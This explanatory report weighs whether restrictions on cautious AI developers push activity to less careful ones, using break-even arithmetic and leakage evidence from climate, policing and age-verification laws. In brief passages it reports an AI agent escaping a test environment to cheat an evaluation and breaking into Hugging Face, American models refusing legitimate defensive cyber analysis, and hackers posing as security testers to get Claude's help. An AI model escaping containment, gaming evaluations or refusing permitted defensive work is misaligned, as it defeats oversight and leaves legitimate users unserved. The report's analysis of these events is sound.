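# Do restrictions on cautious AI developers shift AI to less careful ones?

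## What is the displacement objection, and what must be true for it to hold?

The displacement objection is the argument that restrictions on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly bind developers who are already careful, so customers, researchers, money and technical leadership move to companies and countries with weaker safeguards. The world would then be no safer than before, or less safe. Politicians and companies raise this objection to laws, pauses in development, and the limits that AI companies place on their own products.

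A small instance of displacement occurred in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face wanted a capable model to analyse the attack. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, leading American models declined the task because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, routed cybersecurity questions from its advanced Claude Fable 5 to an older model, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had built protections into GPT-5.6 Sol to block cyber work. So Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine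 how it responds), run it and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Hugging Face ran its own copy, so no provider could block its requests.

"Restriction" here means any limit on building, releasing or using AI, whether a legislature sets it by law, a provider sets it in its access rules, or a developer imposes it on itself. Providers set the limits that Hugging Face ran into. Displacement is use or development that a restriction causes to move to another developer or jurisdiction. Growth that would have happened anyway is not displacement. GLM-5.2 had been climbing the usage charts of developer platforms since its launch in June, and it cost less than its American rivals. Hugging Face also had considerations besides the refusals. In Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, said that working with the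 hosted models had been slower and more expensive, and the company valued keeping the attacker's data and its own credentials on its own machines.

A developer is cautious if its safeguards against the harm in question are stronger than a rival's, and less careful if they are weaker. These labels are relative and don't depend on nationality, and both can apply to the same company. In July OpenAI was refusing its customers' requests for cyber work, yet the agent that broke into Hugging Face was also OpenAI's. One of the company's most powerful models, together with an unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and searched for information that would help it cheat in an evaluation.

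The last term is the value of delay, meaning the harm avoided because a dangerous capability becomes available later than it otherwise would. Part of this is harm that would have happened during the extra months. The rest depends on how people use the time, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. In the statement carried by Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Both parts shrink if a less careful developer offers the same capability during that year or two.

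### Use, development and leadership

The displacement objection involves three things that move at different speeds, though people who raise it often speak of AI "going to China" or "going elsewhere" as if only one thing were moving.

AI use shifts from one developer to another when customers switch. Switching can take just an afternoon, as it nearly did at Hugging Face, because the customer only has to download a file or open another account.

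AI development moves when laboratories, investment, researchers or computing capacity relocate, or when they grow in one country after a restriction stops them from growing in another. Companies have warned governments about this for years. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. But moving a laboratory is much harder than moving a customer. In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Stein-Perlman (2023) named whether a laboratory can "effectively move" as one of the two most important questions he could not answer. A reader, Lukas Gloor, replied that geography and economics limit where it makes sense to build very large data centres, and suggested Canada and Mexico as likely alternatives to the United States. He also thought Canada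 was fairly likely to adopt American rules, in which case a laboratory would gain little by moving there.

A rival can take the lead even if no customers switch developers and no laboratories move. If the leading developer stops or slows down, a follower that continues can eventually overtake it. Most of the political argument concerns this case, which is also the hardest to observe because it depends on what the follower would have achieved if the leader had not slowed down.

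### The four premises

For a restriction to do more harm than good by way of displacement, four things have to be true:

1. The activity moves instead of disappearing.
2. It lands where safeguards are weaker.
3. A substitute exists soon enough to matter.
4. Whoever imposes the restriction cannot extend it to the recipient.

Some activity disappears instead of moving to another developer. A casual user may not bother to find another supplier, and an investor may put the money into something other than AI. If only a fraction moves, the objection weakens roughly in proportion, and if nothing moves, it fails. Nothing moves, for example, if a rule requires only what leading laboratories already do. Stein-Perlman noted that such a rule slows nobody but doesn't improve safety much either. He listed incident reporting and clearer liability among the measures a government can adopt without slowing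 its own developers, so the objection has little force against them. It has more force against rules such as strong limits on large training runs.

The charge that restriction backfires depends on AI development moving to a developer with weaker safeguards. If all of it moves to an equally careful developer, the restriction is futile, which is a serious complaint, but it has not made anyone less safe. If the new developer is more careful, the move is a gain. Stein-Perlman's impression in 2023 was that leading American laboratories were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones, and a good deal of the objection's force depends on that impression.

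The strength of the objection depends partly on the lag between when a cautious developer has a capability ready and when a less careful one offers an equivalent. For Hugging Face the lag was effectively zero, since GLM-5.2 was already a month old. When only one company has a capability, restricting it delays its availability by at least the lag, and the more valuable that delay is, the weaker the objection. The objection fails if the lag lasts longer than the delay is needed, for instance if software companies repair the flaws that a withheld model could find before anyone else has a model able to find them. But a restriction imposed today also uses up some of a country's lead. Stein-Perlman asked whether using up that lead now would sacrifice the chance to use it later, when strong regulation might do more good. A government that believes the most dangerous systems are still to come has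 some reason to keep its lead until then.

The objection is weakened most if its premise about reach is false. If a treaty, a condition of market access or control over the supply of computer chips brings the recipient under the same restriction, the activity has no laxer place to go. The objection is then no longer a reason not to restrict, only a consideration in deciding how widely to restrict. Stein-Perlman thought that international coordination would mostly avoid the problem, but also that China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily. Partial reach weakens the objection without defeating it. Open-weight models are hard to cover because a new rule on their developer doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

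The Hugging Face episode is unusual evidence when measured against these premises. The work moved to a Chinese model that was readily available, and no American rule could have brought it back. But the work was defensive, and nobody became more dangerous because Hugging Face used that model to analyse its own break-in. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, gave CNA a version of the objection that still applies when the displaced work is defensive: safeguards that hold back legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage if attackers still have capable models. The harm then comes from the attackers' access, and the defenders' lost time adds to it. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards had given competitors an opening, but concluded that American companies should keep them and control who gets which capability.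 Within days, OpenAI did something similar by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. A provider that can sort its customers this way can prevent some of the displacement without lifting the restriction for everyone.

### The dispute of September 2026

The objection became central to American politics in September 2026, after Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said they supported slowing down, though in different forms.

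President Donald Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in one of the posts that Business Today reproduced, and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He added that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over American AI companies and had used it to stop them from doing harmful things. The strongest version of his position adds a step he did not state, which is that Washington can regulate the leading AI companies if they are American but not if they are Chinese, so losing the lead would also mean losing the means of control. On this view, even a modest chance of falling behind outweighs a considerable gain in safety at home.

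This argument has two weaknesses. A government that stops companies from doing dangerous things is already restricting them, so the argument can only be about how much to restrict them and how. Trump also wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", and slowing down does the least harm when the lead is long, because the developers who might take over are furthest behind. Stein-Perlman leaned against slowing the leading laboratories, but he listed evidence that foreign ones were further behind among the things that would change his mind.

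Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, first made a broad version of the objection. On 13 September he said that "China will overlap" the United States if the government starts to regulate AI development, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he made a narrower one. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge, with "serious national security implications". He also rejected a transnational regulator, but supported independent auditors and transparency. This position is defensible because auditing slows a developer far less than a halt does, and so helps a rival far less. His opposition to a moratorium is harder to reconcile with his remark that companies which want to slow down should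 do so, since a voluntary American slowdown would also let China catch up. The best defence of the distinction between voluntary and compulsory slowdowns is that a company can reverse its own decision faster than Congress can repeal a law.

The smaller AI companies had a different worry, which partly contradicts Johnson's. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. An industry-wide freeze would preserve that gap, and whoever had the strongest model when it began would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the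 most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, expected locked-out rivals to sell to the incumbents or close. Four consumers had by then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development.

If these critics are right, a freeze moves business towards the companies that proposed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI present themselves as the careful ones. The displacement objection predicts the opposite, that business moves to less careful developers. Both can be true only if the freeze covers smaller domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Which complaint applies therefore depends on whom the restriction covers. If it covers only the leaders, Bellamy's institute can close its six-month gap. Covering every developer would instead protect the leaders'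 position, which is bad for competition but does not shift business to less careful developers.

Chinese commentators saw the American dispute as a disagreement about tactics. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said of the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Coming from a state-run outlet, this is partly advocacy, but Amodei's own text gives their reading some support. Along with a slower pace, he called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese laboratories that, he alleged, train their models on the outputs of American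 ones. From Beijing, a plan that slows American companies a little and Chinese ones a lot looks like a way to preserve the American lead. A government that sees it that way has no reason to join, so the restriction cannot be extended by agreement to the Chinese developers who would benefit from displacement.

Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, proposed to address that difficulty with a negotiated freeze that would bind both countries until they could ensure that AI would not escape human control. Amodei accepted that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation, and argued that any agreement must be either verifiable beyond doubt or limited enough that cheating would not be militarily fatal.

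Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, had already criticized the reasoning itself. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight. Governments that accept this belief drop safeguards to avoid falling behind, but their rivals do the same, so nobody gains much of an advantage and all of them end up with less safe systems. Abiri finds this pattern in both China and the United States. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI kept security assessments and strict content control, but Beijing removed the blanket licensing in its draft, and Reuters reported at the time that it wanted to support the technology's development. In Washington, meanwhile, opponents of regulation describe China as having no rules, although Baidu, one of China's largest technology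 companies, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory assessment.

Abiri argues that the belief needs three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first improves security more than rushing harms it. He disputes the first by citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. Qi cites a gap of 2.7 percent from the 2026 edition. If both editions measure the gap the same way, it has stopped closing but has not widened much. Abiri's evidence on how much oversight slows developers is less relevant, because it comes largely from voluntary risk frameworks, supervised trials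 of financial products and emission standards for cars, none of which resembles a halt to training.

If a lead in AI lasts only months, it is a weak reason to sacrifice safety, but a short lead also supports the displacement objection, because a cautious company that withholds a model can expect a rival to offer an equivalent within months. How much a slowdown helps rivals depends largely on where their capability comes from. Abiri argues that authoritarian governments need not build the most advanced systems themselves, because they can acquire and modify what others have built. To the extent that he is right, an American slowdown also slows the rivals who depend on American work. Rivals who would have made the same advances on their own gain on American developers by the full length of the delay.

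## How much displacement would cancel or reverse a restriction?

A restriction can reduce harm even if some of the restricted activity moves to a less careful developer. How much can move before the benefit is cancelled depends on how much more dangerous the activity becomes when it moves and how long the move takes. This section calculates the break-even point with simple arithmetic that is original to this report and uses illustrative numbers.

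### Break-even when a substitute already exists

Suppose a restriction removes an amount of activity Δ from a cautious developer, and each unit of that activity caused an expected harm h. If nothing moved, harm would fall by hΔ. Now suppose a share λ of the removed activity reappears with a less careful developer. This share is the leakage rate. Each unit causes ρ times as much expected harm there as it did before, and ρ is the hazard ratio. The displaced activity then causes harm of λρhΔ, so total harm falls by

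hΔ(1 − λρ).

The restriction leaves harm unchanged when the leakage rate λ equals 1/ρ. If the activity is three times as dangerous at the less careful developer (ρ = 3), harm falls by 40 percent of hΔ at a leakage rate of 0.2 and does not change at one third. At 0.5, harm rises by 50 percent of hΔ, even though half of the activity has stopped.

Criminologists use a similar test when police work in one area may push crime into the next. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime in a neighbouring area with the change in the area where the police acted. In guidance from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement offset part of the gain, and a quotient below −1 means that it offset all of it. A burglary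 counts the same on either side of the boundary, so ρ is effectively 1 and displacement has to be complete before it cancels the gain. With AI, less displacement is enough to cancel the gain whenever the same request does more harm at another developer. The quotient is positive when crime also falls in the neighbouring area. The counterpart in AI would be a negative leakage rate, for instance if less careful developers copied the restriction.

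Both quantities can be estimated from a study of online forums. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities for 120 days before and after Reddit shut them out and their members moved to their own websites. Daily posts fell by 55 percent in The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and by 73 percent in Incels, a forum for "involuntarily celibate" men, so roughly 45 and 27 percent of the activity leaked. Among The_Donald posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42 percent. If toxicity is the harm of interest, the hazard ratio is about 1.4. Multiplying this by the leaked share gives a λρ of 0.64, so harm fell by a little over a third. Toxicity per post would have had to more than double to cancel the reduction. In Incels, toxicity did not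 change significantly, so harm fell about as much as posting did. These figures leave out harassment and violence away from the forums, where a smaller and angrier group might do more damage.

Estimating ρ for AI takes more than comparing how often two models refuse dangerous requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework of marginal risk, which counts only the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that answers every question about a poison adds little risk if a library book gives the same answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models with such baselines, so most estimates of ρ are poorly supported. ρ can also mislead when its denominator, h, is close to zero. If a cautious developer's safeguards work almost perfectly, ρ is very large, but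 the harm that moves, λρhΔ, may still be small.

The leakage rate is a share of what the restriction removed, so the recipient's growth is a poor measure of it. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models, and found that some new models mainly attract new users while others take demand from rivals. Only the second pattern could be displacement. Market shares are also a poor measure. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading American laboratories accounted for only 23 percent of OpenRouter traffic by July 2026, but their absolute use was still rising.

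### When the substitute arrives late

For Hugging Face a substitute existed from the start. A developer that withholds a new capability may have no rival for months. Suppose it delays a release by D months, and a less careful developer offers an equivalent after a lag of L months, with L shorter than D. Let h now stand for the harm per month that the release would have caused. Nothing can move during the first L months, because there is nowhere to go. For the remaining D − L months, displaced activity causes harm of λρh a month. The net benefit of the delay is

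h[D − λρ(D − L)],

and the delay breaks even when

λρ = D/(D − L).

With no lag, this is the earlier condition, λρ = 1. As L approaches D, the right-hand side grows without limit. If the equivalent takes at least D months to appear, displacement cannot reduce the benefit.

Take a delay of 12 months, a leakage rate of 0.6 and a hazard ratio of 3, so that λρ is 1.8.

| Lag (months) | Months with displacement | Net benefit of the delay |
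|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −9.6h |
| 4 | 8 | −2.4h |
| 5⅓ | 6⅔ | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | +4.8h |
| 12 | 0 | +12h |

With a lag of four months, the calculation is 12 − 1.8 × 8 = −2.4, so the delay is harmful. With a lag of eight months, it is 12 − 1.8 × 4 = +4.8, so the delay is useful. Two people can therefore agree on how many users would leave and how dangerous their activity would become, yet disagree about the restriction because one expects a rival model months earlier than the other. David Bellamy thought his institute trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by six months. With that lag, the example gives a small gain of 1.2h.

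The lag before a substitute appears affects whether a delay reduces or increases harm only when λρ is greater than 1. Below that, a delay reduces harm even if the substitute is available on the first day. Above it, a long delay can be worse than a short one. With a lag of four months, a four-month delay gains 4h, and every further month loses 0.8h, so the gain is gone by the ninth month. With these numbers, a developer would reduce harm most by releasing its model when the substitute appears.

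That advice depends on customers coming back. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4 percent of 170 active users of AI assistants used at least two of them, which suggests that ordinary people can return as easily as they leave. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that accumulated conversations, and the personalization built on them, are hard to move between providers. If all the displaced activity stayed with the less careful developer after the delay ended, monthly harm would exceed its level without the restriction by λ(ρ − 1)h. In the example, that excess is 1.2h a month, which would cancel the gain of 4.8h in four months.

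Displaced money can also shorten the lag. Each month sooner that the equivalent arrives reduces the gain by λρh, or 1.8h in the example, so bringing it forward from eight months to just over five removes the whole gain. The calculation includes only money that a restriction diverts. Less careful developers can attract capital, and CNA reported, for example, that Zhipu AI raised about $4 billion in a Hong Kong share sale in July 2026, but it did not link the sale to American restrictions.

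Even without diverted money, the lag may depend on what the developer withholds. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models people who lack access to a capability and choose how much effort to put into finding a substitute. They might build one, steal the original, buy access through an intermediary, or train a model on another model's outputs (distillation). The more they value access, the more effort they make and the sooner they tend to succeed. So if two capabilities are equally hard to reproduce, the more valuable one will tend to have the shorter lag.

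### What the formulas assume

Both formulas add up harms across developers. This suits fraud and most cyberattacks, where twice as many incidents do roughly twice the damage. It suits a single catastrophe less well, because the least careful developer alone may determine whether it happens.

They also assume that monthly harm is constant, which is unlikely if AI is advancing quickly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Those months are then, on average, fifteen times as dangerous as the earlier ones. A year's delay that loses its first four months to preparation and its last eight to displacement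 could therefore be far better or worse than the constant-harm formula suggests, depending on when the dangerous months fall.

Gan also allows safety research to accumulate. At the rate he assumes, a year of research cuts the hazard at any later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. The formula for delay counts only harm during the delay, so it omits this benefit and undervalues a delay that researchers use well. But slower development can also add danger in Gan's model. If the hazard comes from having a capable model in use, rather than from rushing to the next one, and safety research proceeds at the same pace regardless, slower development lengthens exposure to the hazard.

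The hazard ratio can also change during a delay. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities by November 2026. If a recipient improves its safeguards while the cautious developer is waiting, a calculation using the first month's ρ overstates the harm from displacement.

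Finally, neither formula includes the less careful developer's existing users, because the arithmetic assumes that they do the same harm with or without the restriction. Diverted money makes this assumption false, because it gives them the new capability sooner too. Newcomers can also change the place they join. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined how four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020 affected Voat, a rival site. Toxicity in Voat's general-interest communities doubled, although in most months fewer than 5 percent of the newcomers reached central positions. Users of an AI model rarely meet one another, so newcomers are less likely to affect existing users in this way, but they bring revenue and feedback that can improve the model for everyone.

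### Average users and dangerous users

An average leakage rate can give the wrong sign, because most users do no harm. Imagine that a restriction shuts out 1,000 users, of whom 990 are harmless and 10 are dangerous. One in ten of the harmless users moves to a less careful developer, and so do eight of the ten dangerous ones. The average leakage rate is 10.7 percent. With a hazard ratio of 3, that average implies that harm falls by 68 percent. But all the harm comes from the dangerous group, whose leakage rate is 80 percent, so harm actually rises by 140 percent. The correct calculation applies the formula to each group i separately and adds the results:

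Σ hᵢΔᵢ(1 − λᵢρᵢ).

Dangerous users may well have a higher leakage rate than ordinary customers, who choose models by quality, price and habit. *State of AI* (2026) found that demand on OpenRouter responded only weakly to price, since many users would pay more for a better model or one they trusted. This is weak evidence about people whose requests a provider refuses, because they cannot get the answer by paying more. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 called DeepSeek the "AI of choice for Chinese hackers" because it combined reasonable power with weak safeguards. Cost mattered too, as the researchers had recorded no incident with Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

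In the Reddit communities, the members who moved had been much more active than average. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the old and new sites and found that The_Donald members who moved had averaged 127 posts on Reddit in the preceding 120 days, against 37 for all members. In Incels the averages were 320 and 20. Counting only the people who moved would therefore have understated how much activity moved. However, the matched members posted less after the move.

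Cautious providers have already lost or removed some dangerous users. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts it linked to malicious cyber activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The leakage was complete, but OpenAI found little sign of harm. On one of the platforms the campaign used, its most successful meme got 108 views.

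A new restriction has little effect on people who already use a less careful developer. Suppose that nine of the ten dangerous users in the earlier example had moved before the restriction began. If each does one unit of harm at the cautious developer and three at the other, the total starts at 28 units. Shutting out the tenth user, who has an 80 percent chance of moving, raises the expected total to 29.4. That is an increase of 5 percent, compared with 140 percent when all ten start at the cautious developer. Displacement is then a much weaker objection to the restriction, but there is also little hope that the restriction will prevent much misuse.

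Other dangerous users stay with the cautious developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, criminals and commercial spyware vendors whom the company caught using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, it found no such misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models with greatly reducing their use for harmful cyber tasks. If the safeguards did turn some attackers away, some of them may have moved to Anthropic's own weaker models, where its staff could still detect and ban them. That would be much less worrying than if they had moved to models running on their own computers.

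Companies can measure only part of this movement. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid monitoring. A provider seldom learns what users do after it refuses them. The Takaichi case is unusual because the user came back and described it. Counting the people who switch is also too coarse, because a refusal may displace only one step of their work. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers increasingly appeared to use several models for one operation.

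The hazard ratio also varies between users. TeamT5 found that one group of hackers had posed as an engineer running security tests to persuade Claude to help it move through a Taiwanese company's systems. For people who can deceive a cautious provider's model, a less careful provider's model offers little extra help, and ρ exceeds 1 mainly because the less careful provider won't notice and ban them. Less skilled users may gain much more from a model that complies at once, but they may never look for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes the many users of open-weight models who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from the highly motivated malicious actors who are the concern.

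Commey makes this distinction in his model by separating sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic ones and defenders. He assumes that a sophisticated adversary needs about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and a defender about 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have one. Immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39 percent of those adversaries, the remaining 50 percent of defenders, and nearly all the opportunists, who have almost no other route. Withholding the model holds back defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it also keeps the model from opportunists, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. For defenders, h is negative because their work prevents harm. When they find a substitute elsewhere, as Hugging Face did, displacement makes the restriction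 less harmful.

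## How much displacement have other fields measured?

Governments and companies have often restricted something in one place while people could still get it elsewhere. Researchers studying climate policy, policing and website regulation have measured how much activity moved as a result. Their estimates of this leakage range from below zero to above 100 percent, but are typically between 25 and 50 percent.

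### Carbon leakage

Carbon leakage is the change in greenhouse gas emissions that a country or region's climate policy causes outside its borders. Economists usually state it as a rate, dividing the increase in emissions outside by the reduction inside. If a policy cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and raises emissions abroad by 27 tonnes, the leakage rate is 27 percent.

This rate is calculated from tonnes of carbon, so it already includes any difference in emissions per unit at the new location. If a fifth of the lost output moves to factories that emit twice as much per unit, leakage is 40 percent. The rate therefore corresponds to λρ in the break-even formula, not λ alone, and a policy fails to reduce total emissions only when the rate reaches 100 percent.

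*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. In the 25 simulation studies with comparable rates, leakage ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent. Simulations compare the same economy with and without the policy, which removes outside influences, but the results depend heavily on the model. Models that let prices and incomes adjust throughout the economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models did.

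Estimated leakage depended heavily on the share of world emissions that a scheme covered, falling by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional tenth. In one simulation, leakage from lost competitiveness was 28 percent if the European Union acted without China and 3 percent if China joined. Countermeasures such as a charge on the carbon content of imports helped less, lowering leakage by about 9 points. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), an earlier review of such simulations, put the effect of border charges at 6 points. A higher carbon price hardly changed the leakage rate, which is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. A higher price gives companies more reason to leave, but it also cuts more emissions at home.

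Studies of schemes already in operation give a different picture. Chen and colleagues pooled those with a low risk of bias:

| Where leakage could appear | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
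| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The rows show effects on different outcomes, not leakage rates, so they can't be ranked by size. Only the effect on investment is clearly different from zero.

Most studies of the EU's emissions trading system found no leakage through trade, but they mainly cover its first three phases, when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. The companies most likely to lose business to foreign competitors therefore paid little of the cost. These studies are reasonable evidence that a restriction need not cause leakage if it spares the most exposed firms, but weak evidence about a restriction that spares nobody. Recession, demand and electricity prices also affected trade more than the permits did, which makes a small effect from the permits hard to detect.

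The investment results bear on the pollution-haven hypothesis, the idea that polluting industries move to countries with lax environmental rules. Companies under the EU system and China's regional pilot schemes put more of their new investment in places without a carbon price. In China this happened within about three years, at an average price of only $5 a tonne. The shift was larger in industries that need little fixed capital and can move easily. But several of these studies count new subsidiaries instead of emissions, and a subsidiary abroad doesn't always replace one at home. China's Belt and Road programme was also making foreign investment cheaper at the time. The evidence better supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which rules influence where companies build next, than one in which existing industry relocates.

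Leakage is negative when emissions also fall outside the regulated area. Companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes in Japan also reduced emissions at their unregulated sites, apparently because energy-saving practices spread within the company. Clean technology developed under a carbon price can spread abroad and reduce emissions there. Regulated industries can also draw labour and capital away from unregulated ones, which then produce and emit less.

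### Crime prevention

Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder in a particular place, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. Its critics have long argued that offenders go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009) tested this in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* by reviewing evaluations of such projects. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 included some check for effects beyond the target, and these yielded 574 observations.

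Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations. In 27 percent, the benefit spread to places or crimes that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, a burglar who hears about new cameras may not know which streets have them, so he avoids the neighbouring streets too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that when displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the gain.

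The 26 percent is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not a leakage rate. In each of those observations, a few crimes or nearly all of them could have been displaced. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and readers should treat the figures as a general guide. The evaluations also used different methods to detect displacement. One that covered only the adjoining streets would miss a burglar who drove across town or switched to fraud. The review does refute the claim that displacement is inevitable.

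### Age checks on adult websites

American pornography laws are a closer parallel to restrictions on AI, because the substitute for a restricted website is another website. In January 2023 Louisiana began to require sites with substantial adult content to verify that their visitors were adults, and other states followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, complied in Louisiana and blocked all visitors from nearly every other state that passed a law. XVideos, its largest rival, ignored the laws. XVideos's owner is based in the Czech Republic, where American states have trouble collecting fines.

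In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024 to measure the effect of state age-verification laws. They compared states that had these laws with a synthetic control, a statistical combination of states where no such law was in force, built to match the affected states' earlier search trends. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than in this comparison group, and searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher.

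Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. For every 100 searches XVideos started with, it gained about 48 (a 48.1 percent rise), while Pornhub lost 153 (a 51 percent fall from 300). About 31 percent of the lost searches therefore reappeared at XVideos. Lang and colleagues likewise estimate that the net reduction was about two thirds of the fall at Pornhub.

Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6 percent. In an analysis for the Phoenix Center, a think tank, George Ford found that searches for "VPN" jumped by 47 percent in the first week of an American law and stayed high for about 20 weeks. Some Italians also turned to VPNs when their country lost access to ChatGPT in 2023.

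Search data can't show how many people used a VPN, or what they did with it. Google assigns searches to states by internet address, so a Texan using a VPN may be counted in another state or country, and Pornhub can appear to have lost a user who still visits it. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided this problem by using a panel of about 550,000 internet users who had agreed to have their browsing recorded. The panel company knew where they lived whether or not they used a VPN. The paper compared states where Pornhub shut down with states where it had not yet shut down or never did, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to 8 weeks after.

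In the second month, 59 percent of the time that people had spent on complying sites stayed there, 21 percent moved to sites that ignored the law, and 21 percent stopped. Most complying sites were blocked, so Brown and colleagues attribute the 59 percent mainly to VPNs. The laws therefore cut time on complying sites by about 41 percent, and half of that time moved to sites that ignored the law, a leakage rate of about 50 percent. Sites that ignored the law had already held half of the market, so total time on the top 25 sites fell by only about 10 percent.

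The 50 percent estimate is probably better, because nearly all the displaced time went to two sites, XVideos and XNXX, and the search study left out XNXX. But the panel doesn't record private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices are desktop computers, although people watch most pornography on phones.

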